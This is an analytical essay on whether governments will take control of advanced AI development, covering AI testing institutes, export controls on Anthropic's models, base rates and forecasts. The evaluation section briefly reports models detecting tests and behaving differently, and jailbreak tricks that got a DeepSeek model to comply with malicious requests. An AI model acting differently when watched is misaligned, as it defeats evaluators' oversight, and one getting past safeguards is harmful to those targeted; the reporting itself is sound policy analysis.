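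The Energy Department's Genesis Mission comes closest to an actual project. Trump's November 2025 order calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department is connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, which researchers are supposed to use for problems such as fusion and new materials. Its national laboratories are well suited to this, and the work could be valuable without any breakthrough in AI. But the order did not ask the department to build AGI, and the department announced only about $320 million for the mission's first awards, which is what the Manhattan Project spent every week or two in today's money.

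### How governments test AI themselves

An AI model is much easier to test than a hafnium bomb, because the government can ask the developer for access. Britain set up the first institute to test AI models in November 2023, after giving a predecessor task force £100 million. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and receives about £66 million a year. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department.

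Evaluators test a model's hacking ability by giving it tasks with results they can check, such as breaking into a practice network. They let it use ordinary software tools, set the number of attempts, and compare its score with those of other models or skilled people. In separate tests, they try to trick the model into helping with requests it should refuse.

High scores are more informative than low ones, because a model that fails to break into the practice network might succeed with better instructions or more computing time. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Ideally, evaluators would make the test undetectable to the model, much as investigators in the bomb detector trials had to keep the answer from the operator.

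DeepSeek, a Chinese company, caused a panic in the American stock market in January 2025 with its R1 model, which the investor Marc Andreessen called "AI's Sputnik moment". That September the American center published results for three DeepSeek models and several American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An OpenAI model matched DeepSeek's performance at an average cost 35% lower. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

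This was a much better response to a rival's apparent lead than the Pentagon's reaction to hafnium, because someone measured the lead. The center was not disinterested, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. But anyone could check its work by repeating the tests, because DeepSeek lets people download its models. The larger problem is that the results soon went out of date. A failed hafnium experiment is still good evidence twenty years later, but an AI evaluation applies to one model, and developers release new ones every few months.

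Since June 2026 American intelligence has had a formal role in testing AI models. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

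The arrangement is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a developer could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the agencies that inspect the models are now also customers for them.

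### Restricting chips and models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, its new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

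The department had already gone further by restricting AI models themselves. On June 12, ten days after Trump ruled out using his order to create a licensing requirement, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that imposed one under export control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and use the models to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut both models off for everyone.

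On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic then said it would give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

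The legal basis was uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

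The security concern may well have been justified, since a model that can write working attacks is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the government shut down two products worldwide before anyone outside it could see the evidence. Ten days earlier it had announced a testing process, due by August 1, which it had not yet finished. If there had been a test with a preset threshold, Anthropic would have known beforehand what result would stop a release.

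The European Union has written down more of its powers in advance. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. But Europe has few leading developers of its own, and a company can respond by keeping a model out of the European market.

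### China's plan and the question of a secret project

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came out less than two months after AlphaGo's match in Wuzhen, too soon for the match to have prompted it, and the government had already published a three-year AI program in May 2016. AlphaGo probably made it easier to approve what some officials already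 wanted, as Sputnik had in Washington.

Less money followed than many Americans supposed. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018. Even the high estimate was below the 0.1% threshold, which was about $14 billion for China that year.

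Spending has grown since then, mostly on chips and data centers. In 2024 China set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest over fifteen years, or less than 0.02% of Chinese GDP a year. Bank of America, using a much broader measure, forecast government capital spending on AI of up to 400 billion yuan in 2025, or nearly 0.3% of GDP. If that is right, China has already made a large commitment to AI by the standard used here, though to an industry and not to a single project. Much of the money, however, would have gone into data centers that also do ordinary computing.

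The Chinese state has more control over its AI developers than Washington has over American ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public chatbots or similar services that could influence public opinion. In 2025, news organizations reported that the authorities had restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees.

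It is much less clear that China has a state project to build AGI. The government supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, and DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal. But the institute's name is weak evidence of a crash program, and the government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. China's leading models come from competing companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and these companies let foreigners download many of them. A government racing in secret toward a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow this.

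None of this can rule out a secret project. But American analysts once mistook a rocket test site for a beam weapon, so a large, unexplained building doesn't by itself show that there is one. Peierls had a better method when he checked whether German physicists were still publishing. A Chinese AGI project would need many of the country's best researchers and a large share of its scarce advanced chips. If well-known engineers suddenly went quiet, or companies that had been buying chips ran short of them, that would be better evidence than a satellite photograph.

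### Public money and private money

For the United States, the threshold for a large commitment is now about $30 billion a year. The largest relevant item in recent American budgets is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for drones and other autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Civilian agencies spend about $3 billion a year on AI research. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has described plans for seven "gigafactories", large computing centers for AI, costing about €30 billion. The table spreads that cost over five years, which is an assumption.

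| Program | Approximate cost | Share of GDP per year | Large commitment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission, first awards | $320 million | 0.001% | No |
| Pentagon agreements with four AI developers | Up to $400 million a year | 0.001% | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 0.002% | No |
| US civilian AI research | $3 billion a year | 0.01% | No |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion in all | 0.03% | No |
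| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.04% | No |
| Chinese government capital spending on AI, 2025 | Up to 400 billion yuan | 0.3% | Yes, if the estimate is right |

None of the American programs in the table is a large commitment, even combined. The true total is higher, since the table excludes secret intelligence budgets, but those would have to include another $13 billion a year in AI spending for the total to reach the threshold. The drone program alone would cross it with a budget a little more than twice the 2026 request, which Congress could approve in a single year. That would be a large commitment to unmanned weapons, many of which need only modest AI.

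The United States also has not reorganized a national effort around AI, which would count as a big bet too. The Autonomous Warfare Command would reorganize only part of the military. The Genesis Mission is billed as a national effort, but it has not taken researchers or computers away from the companies that lead the field. The steering committee and the Super Intelligence Force are studies. With the chip rule and the letter to Anthropic, the government used its legal power but hardly any of its money.

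Private companies, by contrast, are spending at a higher rate than any government program described here. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers for AI. Some of this spending is outside the United States, but the total is equivalent to about 2% of American GDP, or five times the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took at their peaks. When Trump announced the Stargate data center project at the White House in January 2025, its backers promised up to $500 billion of private money over four years.

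Private funding weakens the case for a Manhattan Project for AI, because the government would have to pay for work that investors are already funding. It also makes spending a poor measure of government control. The June letter cost the American government almost nothing, yet for two weeks nobody outside Anthropic could use two of the most capable AI models in the world. Some analysts call it "soft nationalization" when a government gradually gains control over private AI companies through rules, contracts and pressure, without a change of ownership.

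## How often do governments control the development of major technologies?

The American government controlled the Manhattan Project from the first contracts to the finished bombs, but today private companies decide how to build advanced AI. One way to estimate how likely that is to change is to count how often the government controlled comparable technologies in the past. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is the base rate.

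The answer can depend on which technologies are counted. The government-controlled share would be close to 100% in a sample of atomic bombs, Moon rockets and spy satellites, but close to zero in a sample of search engines, smartphones and social networks. Advanced AI has something in common with both groups, because armies want it and companies sell it to the public.

### A list of 27.5 innovations

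Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, compiled a list of 27.5 important innovations dating from 1886 to 2023, apparently counting one of them as half. The list covers general-purpose technologies such as the computer, ambitious goals that scientists openly pursued, and technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses.

The US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 technologies, or 28%, if control means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and using a technology just before it first succeeded. The first synthetic virus, made in 2002, counts fully, while the automobile and the laser do not count. The electronic computer counts as a third because several groups developed it under different arrangements.

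| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costly | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Less costly | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

An innovation is "costly" here if whoever completed it spent a share of the economy that would be worth more than $1 billion today.

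These differences rest on very few cases, which limits their use for forecasting AI, a costly technology that has become part of a rivalry with China. If a historian reclassified just one of the three costly government innovations as private, the rate for costly innovations would fall from 3 in 8 to 2 in 8, or 25%, about the same as for cheaper ones. Even if the eight were a random sample from a much larger set, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

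The difference between war and peace is no more certain. After rounding, governments controlled 5 of 15 wartime innovations and 2 of 12 peacetime ones. If those 7 were distributed at random among the 27, at least 5 would fall in wartime about 30% of the time. The wartime cases also all date from 1914 to 1991, while most of the peacetime ones come from before or after, so something else about that era could explain the higher rate.

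The list shows no clear decline in the government's share since the Cold War, though it is too short to rule one out.

### Defining a government-led AI project

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to combine this kind of counting with expert judgment. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

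The workshop needed a milestone more definite than "transformative AI". Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose AIR-10, a hypothetical AI system that makes AI research and development ten times faster. The speedup covers leading teams' work on algorithms and new model designs, but not better chips or the engineering of large training runs. In principle, someone could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 and others one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the quality of the results without knowing which teams had used the new system. If nobody ran such a test, a panel of experts would decide whether a system qualified.

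A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops, and also acquires the finished model. If the White House got daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but let the company finish the model and release it, the project would not count because the government never acquired the model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not be enough either, unless the government also controlled the training.

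For the main question, participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire AIR-10, assuming it first appeared in the United States by the end of 2035.

### Five reference classes

To help them, Anderson-Samways and Delaney classified 35 past American innovations, using five reference classes.

| Reference class | Why advanced AI might belong in it | Share led by the government |
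| --- | --- | --- |
| Megaprojects that cost more than 0.1% of GDP | It may need vast sums | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | It is difficult, and serious researchers are trying to build it | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | It has both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | It will affect many industries | 40% |
| Historically significant AI models | It will build on them | 23% |

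With so few innovations spread over five classes, each class must be small. For example, 7 cases out of 9 would give a share of 78%, and reclassifying one of them would change that share by 11 percentage points.

The effect of choosing a reference class is easy to see with only the top and bottom rows. If *w* is the weight on megaprojects and the rest of the weight is on past AI, the estimate is

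*w* × 78% + (1 − *w*) × 23%.

Someone who thinks AI is mostly like a megaproject might set *w* at 0.8 and get 67%. Equal weights give about 50%, and a weight of 0.2 gives 34%. These estimates use the same historical data and differ only in the judgment about which past technologies AI resembles.

Participants had a more elaborate tool that used all five classes. It estimated how much each feature, such as being dual-use, raised or lowered the chance of government leadership, then predicted that chance for a technology with all five features. With equal weights, the prediction was 59%, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%. A plain average of the five shares is 52%, so the answer also depends on how one combines the classes.

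### Why participants gave a lower number

The average final estimate was 34%, well below the tool's 59%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

Three participants thought national security would push the government toward a project, particularly if China seemed to be catching up with or overtaking the United States. Another cited the government's long involvement in risky technology, though there have been fewer government-led projects since the Cold War.

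Participants gave more reasons to doubt that the government would start a project. Four expected it to support private companies and let them keep the lead, because it trusted markets or lacked its own experts. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government to organize a project. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. One doubted that the government would spend enough to compete, and another thought officials might not notice AIR-10 at all, because faster AI research is less dramatic than other milestones.

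The argument about timing looks stronger now than it did in 2025. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, a government that has not yet started a project has little time left to build AIR-10 first. But the signers also asked the government to develop ways to control the pace of automated research, so officials are now less likely to overlook the milestone.

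### Five ways to run a project

Participants also divided their 34% among five kinds of project.

| Form | Probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | It could use talent from several companies without picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company accepts a contract | 9% | The company wants to build AIR-10 anyway and would gain money and some legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
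| One government laboratory does all the work | 4% | The government could ban private research and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| The government takes over a company's project during training | 4% | A sudden disaster might call for quick action | The public and industry would probably object, and employees might resign |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% | A military rival might suddenly gain very advanced capabilities | Companies are already trying to build AIR-10 |

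The first form is the most likely, partly because its definition covers any combination of two or more laboratories, public or private. It also might need little public money, since the government could coordinate companies that already have their own funding.

Participants gave government laboratories a much smaller role than they have had in the past. Of the 27.5 innovations on the list, 7.7 were under government control. Government employees completed about 6 of those, and contractors completed the rest. That count includes the Manhattan Project's scientists as government employees, though many came from universities. A similar arrangement for AI would probably need scientists from companies.

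The 3% figure for legal compulsion predates Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The threat makes compulsion easier to imagine, but it shouldn't raise the figure much because it concerned an existing product.

Participants saw a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge of a government-led project that succeeded. Combined with the 34%, this gives about a 16% chance that one of them would control the first AIR-10. Policy experts put the chance of military or intelligence control at 53%, while forecasters put it at 40%. The case for military control is that national security would be the main reason for such a project and the Pentagon has a large budget. The case against it is that the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and a military project might exclude the foreign researchers on whom the leading companies depend. Past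 government-led projects suggest a higher chance of military control, with a simple average of 77% across the reference classes, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney had not calculated this by the time of the workshop.

### How little anyone changed their mind

Participants first made estimates alone. They then saw one another's figures and reasons, studied the reference classes, and discussed their disagreements before giving final answers. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, and those who named a particular class mentioned megaprojects most often.

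Most of the changes were small, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe the average change as fairly small. Participants' initial estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in their final ones, though that figure alone would not show that people hardly moved, because it would be 100% if everyone had raised their estimate by 20 points. Participants also did not become more certain, as the average width of their ranges went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

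The 34% is therefore mostly an average of what eleven people already believed. It would have been 6 points lower if only forecasters had been invited and 6 points higher if only policy experts had, so the choice of participants matters, much as the choice of past cases does. There is also little evidence on how accurate such forecasts are over ten years. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies of the long-range accuracy of Delphi, the older method their workshop was based on.

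### Forecasts from websites

Public forecasts give lower odds. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a 13% chance that a government project will develop the first transformative AI. The figure apparently comes from *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), a question on Metaculus, a site where volunteers post forecasts. It was 15% in July 2025, though the probabilities for all types of group added up to 106%.

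Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) put the chance that this group will be part of a government project at 10% in October 2024 and 11% in late October 2026. Over those two years, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the government forced Anthropic to shut off two models. Forecasters may have thought these events made little difference, but the number of participants grew only from 90 to 97, so some of the forecasts may be old.

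Metaculus forecasters disagree with the workshop by more than the difference between their estimates. Their question counts a project by any government, including China's, and does not require the AI to arrive by 2035. Both differences should make a government project more likely, yet their estimate of 11% is less than half of what even the workshop's forecasters gave. Their question is also about AGI, which would usually come after AIR-10 and so should give governments more time to act.

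Some forecasting questions have much higher probabilities, but their conditions are easier to meet. As of November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) had a 20% chance of a takeover before 2029. On Kalshi, a betting market, the price for the government taking operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 implied a 37% chance in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*. By June it was 40%, but Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded. Each pays at most $1, so too little money was involved to make the price reliable. Taking over a small company that never builds advanced AI could settle either question.

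### Problems with counting innovations

A list of innovations contains only technologies that worked, so it omits failures such as the nuclear-powered aircraft. This is partly justified, because the workshop question also assumed success and asked only who would achieve it. But such a list cannot show how often a government that starts a project is the first to develop the technology. Metaculus forecasters seem to expect a project, since their median date for the launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style effort toward AGI is February 2028. They could still be right to give governments only an 11% chance of developing the first AGI, if such a project starts too late or a company beats it. The launch date deserves little confidence, because in late October 2026 the forecasters' range still began that July, three months earlier.

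Another difficulty is deciding when a technology was invented. The airplane counts as private on the list of 27.5 because the Wright brothers built the first one, although governments later paid for much of its development. Dating AI to Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s could give the Navy some credit for funding it, while dating it to the image-recognition program of 2012 would credit a university team. It is just as hard to say which step toward AIR-10 will be decisive.

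The entries also vary in breadth, from nanotechnology to a specific method for helping a virus infect new hosts. Splitting a broad entry into several inventions would change the base rate, though the history would be the same. International projects are hard to classify. The list counts the decoding of the human genome as outside US government control, even though the government began the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left that project out of their 35 cases because it was not exclusively American.

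Private spending on AI is a more serious problem, because it makes megaprojects, the class with the highest base rate, a weaker comparison. Governments probably led most megaprojects because hardly anyone else could pay for them. Technology companies are already paying for AI on that scale, so its high cost is no longer a good reason to expect the government to take over. Megaprojects therefore deserve less weight than past AI models, which moves the estimate toward the participants' 34% and away from the tool's 59%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney point out that a major national security shock could still lead the government to outspend industry.

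The strict definition keeps the question clear but excludes much of what governments are likely to do. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would not count, because the government had neither directed their training nor acquired them. Buying shares in AI companies, a possibility Fortune (2026) discussed the same month after federal deals with companies such as Intel, would not count by itself. If a company built AIR-10 and the government built something more powerful a year later, that would not count either, though several participants thought officials might care more about those later systems. The 66% chance of no government-led project by this definition therefore includes futures with very little government control and futures with a great deal of it.

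## When and how might states move further on AI?

Base rates give rough odds that a government will lead an AI project, but they don't show when it might start one or what would push it to. Several forecasters have tried to predict the sequence of events, and by December 2026 enough time had passed to check the early parts of their accounts against events.

### A government project by 2028

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known prediction. In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and perhaps by late 2026. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing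 and Lockheed Martin do, so the military would not necessarily employ the researchers itself.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to act once most leading scientists and officials agreed that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, was close. He thought they would be persuaded partly by a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or by the discovery of Chinese spies in AI companies. He compared this to early 2020, when officials dismissed Covid for weeks before Congress quickly appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

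The early part of this forecast has held up well. A congressional commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project within months of his essay, and Anthropic's Mythos model gave officials something like the hacking demonstration he predicted. In November 2026 a defense news site reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year (Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*). But the companies have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secure site, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars, though the forecast allows two more years for these steps.

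The Covid comparison makes a fast project look easier than it would be. Most of the 2020 money went to households, businesses and local governments, often through existing agencies and banks. An AGI project would need a new organization, and someone would have to decide which companies to include and who would run it.

Aschenbrenner also argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and that a chief executive should not command a decisive weapon. Those are good reasons for some government control, but they don't show that the government has to run the research. It could require guards and background checks, and veto dangerous uses, while leaving the companies to train their models.

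### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, and the American government becomes more involved in the company in response. OpenBrain's leaders sign a contract to stay on good terms with the president. In one of the two endings, the government combines the leading AI projects under OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers to check its work.

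No one has publicly confirmed a theft like this. The scenario's guess about the contract was better, at least for OpenAI, which agreed to let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", with some stated exceptions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic refused similar terms, which led to a court fight that was not in the scenario. In the scenario, China also sends all its new AI chips to one giant site from 2026, but China's leading models still come from competing companies.

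Two of the forecasters have graded the technical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had it, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The scenario begins in April 2025, so at that pace an event it places *m* months later would arrive after

*m* ÷ 0.75 months.

The theft, at about month 22, would move to September 2027, and superintelligence, at about month 33, would move to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimates are later, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. They also said that when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Governments can react faster or slower than the technology moves, so we can learn little about politics by rescaling the whole story.

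### Gradual control

The soft nationalization model predicts that the American government will tighten its control over AI companies only as far as its security concerns require, and take one over only as a last resort. Its options range from mild to severe. The government could place a permanent official in a company, demand a list of the company's customers, require approval for large training runs, appoint a board member, or make itself the only distributor of a model.

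The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, describes an order in which governments might take such measures. The government first requires tests and reports so that it can see what the companies are doing. It then makes some releases subject to its approval, and later brings the companies into classified work and gives them priority for chips and power. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if all these steps fail or a crisis occurs.

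This forecast fits 2026 better than the other two, but the steps happened out of order. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in February, before the government had a regular way to test new models. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June and lifted the restrictions within three weeks. By then, according to the Cairo Review, Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency. The government seems to have used whatever power was available at the time and sometimes given it up again, so its control may not keep growing. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because almost anything short of a takeover counts in its favor.

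### Is AI more like electricity or a bomb?

Aschenbrenner's critics point out that, by his reasoning, electricity would have led to a Manhattan Project too. Armies cannot fight without electric power, steel or jet engines, yet the American government mostly buys these from an open industry and keeps only the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. If AI is a general input like electricity, the military can buy a commercial model and add its own secret data and tools.

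The disagreement is largely about how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. Mythos 5 could find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them with little secret engineering by the military. Someone who steals a model also gets a working copy, whereas someone who steals a jet engine blueprint still needs a factory. Hacking is therefore the strongest case for treating AI like a bomb. For logistics, intelligence analysis and most other military work, AI is still more like electricity.

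### The triggers in December 2026

The historical comparison tested six possible triggers for a large commitment. Some are easier to find in AI than in most of the earlier cases.

| Trigger | Status | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable numerical estimate | Present for capability | A number that shows what military advantage a given capability would bring |
| Independent confirmation | Present | Tests that stay current as models change |
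| Feared rival | Present | Public evidence of a Chinese crash program |
| Sudden shock | Partly present | An event that alarms the public as well as officials |
| Patron with access to the top | Partly present | A specific program for the patron to propose |
| Defined military job | Partly present | A job that buying commercial models would not do |

#### Capability

The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks it was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the time horizon *t* months after November 2026 will be

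27 × 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6) hours.

That gives about 270 hours after a year, or nearly seven working weeks. It reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after about 22 months, in the fall of 2028. If doublings slow to every six months, it reaches that point around the end of 2029.

Officials never had a measurement like this for the hafnium bomb. But while officials could work out from uranium's critical mass whether an aircraft could carry a bomb, a general can't work out from a time horizon what a model could do in a war. A commander would also want the model to succeed much more than half the time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) warn that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up the programmers' work.

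Outsiders can at least check AI companies' claims. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes a warning that the companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising what their models can do, so the government needs to be able to test the models itself.

#### A rival and a shock

The size of the American lead over China may matter more than fear of China, which is common, since such fear did not reliably predict earlier commitments. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the lead to be only about two months at the start of 2027 on each of three measures of AI capability. Such a small lead is a reason to act quickly, but also a reason to avoid a takeover, because a merger that disrupted research for three months could eliminate it. The real lead may be larger if American companies are holding back stronger models.

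Mythos has been the closest thing to a shock so far. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that in April 2026, before Mythos was released, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned AI executives about the security of their models. But Mythos mainly alarmed officials and specialists, not the whole country as Pearl Harbor and Sputnik did.

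#### A patron and a job

The Super Intelligence Force includes people who can get a decision from the president. Trump announced the force days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). As far as the public knows, it has no proposal as specific as Bush's uranium program or Valley's use of Whirlwind. The people best able to write such a proposal work for the AI companies, which would lose some of their independence if the government adopted it.

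Hacking is a defined military use for AI. According to reports cited by the Cairo Review, the National Security Agency has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But the agency could get the model by working with Anthropic, without controlling how the company trained it. According to Fudan University scholars, Trump's June memorandum gives security agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt models from several companies and depend less on any one of them. A government planning a single national project would be less likely to want this.

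### Differences from the Manhattan Project

Vannevar Bush could offer physicists a laboratory and materials that no university could afford. AI researchers already get the equivalent from their employers. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye points out that nearly all the leading teams trace back to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. If the government took over a company and its best researchers resigned, the government would be left with computers and a model that would soon be out of date.

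Nuclear explosives also had no civilian customers in 1942. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a St. Louis Federal Reserve analysis that attributes about 38% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending. Some economists dispute the figure, but any president would hesitate to disrupt such an important industry. The economy's dependence on AI could also make officials want to rescue the industry if it failed.

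AI also improves in many steps, so there may be no equivalent of the first chain reaction or bomb test to force a decision. Officials can always wait for the next model, which makes delay more likely and an outside event more important in prompting action.

### Six routes

A state that wants more control over AI has at least six ways to get it, and each would suit a different event.

| Route | What the state gets | Event that would favor it |
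| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying | Use of a finished model | Continued steady progress |
| Compelled access | A model, or changes to one, on the state's terms | A war, or a refusal by an indispensable supplier |
| Licensing | A veto over release or training | A serious attack or accident involving a public model |
| Consortium | Combined researchers and computers | A Chinese lead, or proof that China had stolen a top model |
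| Ownership | Shares, and possibly control | The financial failure of a leading company |
| Negotiated limit | Restraint by a rival as well as at home | A near-disaster that frightened both governments |

States buy AI from companies by default, which works as long as the companies want the government's business. Compelling companies is faster but may not produce good work, because researchers cannot be ordered to have good ideas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) says the Defense Production Act might even let a president centralize AGI development.

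Licensing looks like the most natural next step, because the Commerce Department has imposed it once by letter. It costs the government little and leaves research in private hands. But it depends on capable inspectors, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to federal agencies have weakened the government's capacity for inspection.

Laye models a consortium on Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid vaccines. The government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. Vaccine companies had a strong reason to cooperate because the government paid for factories and promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But AI companies already have investors and customers, so Washington would have to offer them something else, such as electricity, security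 or permission to work together without breaking competition law.

Government ownership of stakes in AI companies, once a fringe idea, is now under open negotiation. OpenAI has proposed giving the government a 5% stake, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other companies do the same (Patterson and Mallaby, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). A stake of that size would give the government a share of the profits but not control over training. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) put the chance of a federal stake in Anthropic by January 2027 at 20%.

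A bankruptcy could give the government much more control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes public ownership if the companies fail financially. None of the three large commitments in the historical comparison started with a financial crisis, so the triggers drawn from them might not include financial failure.

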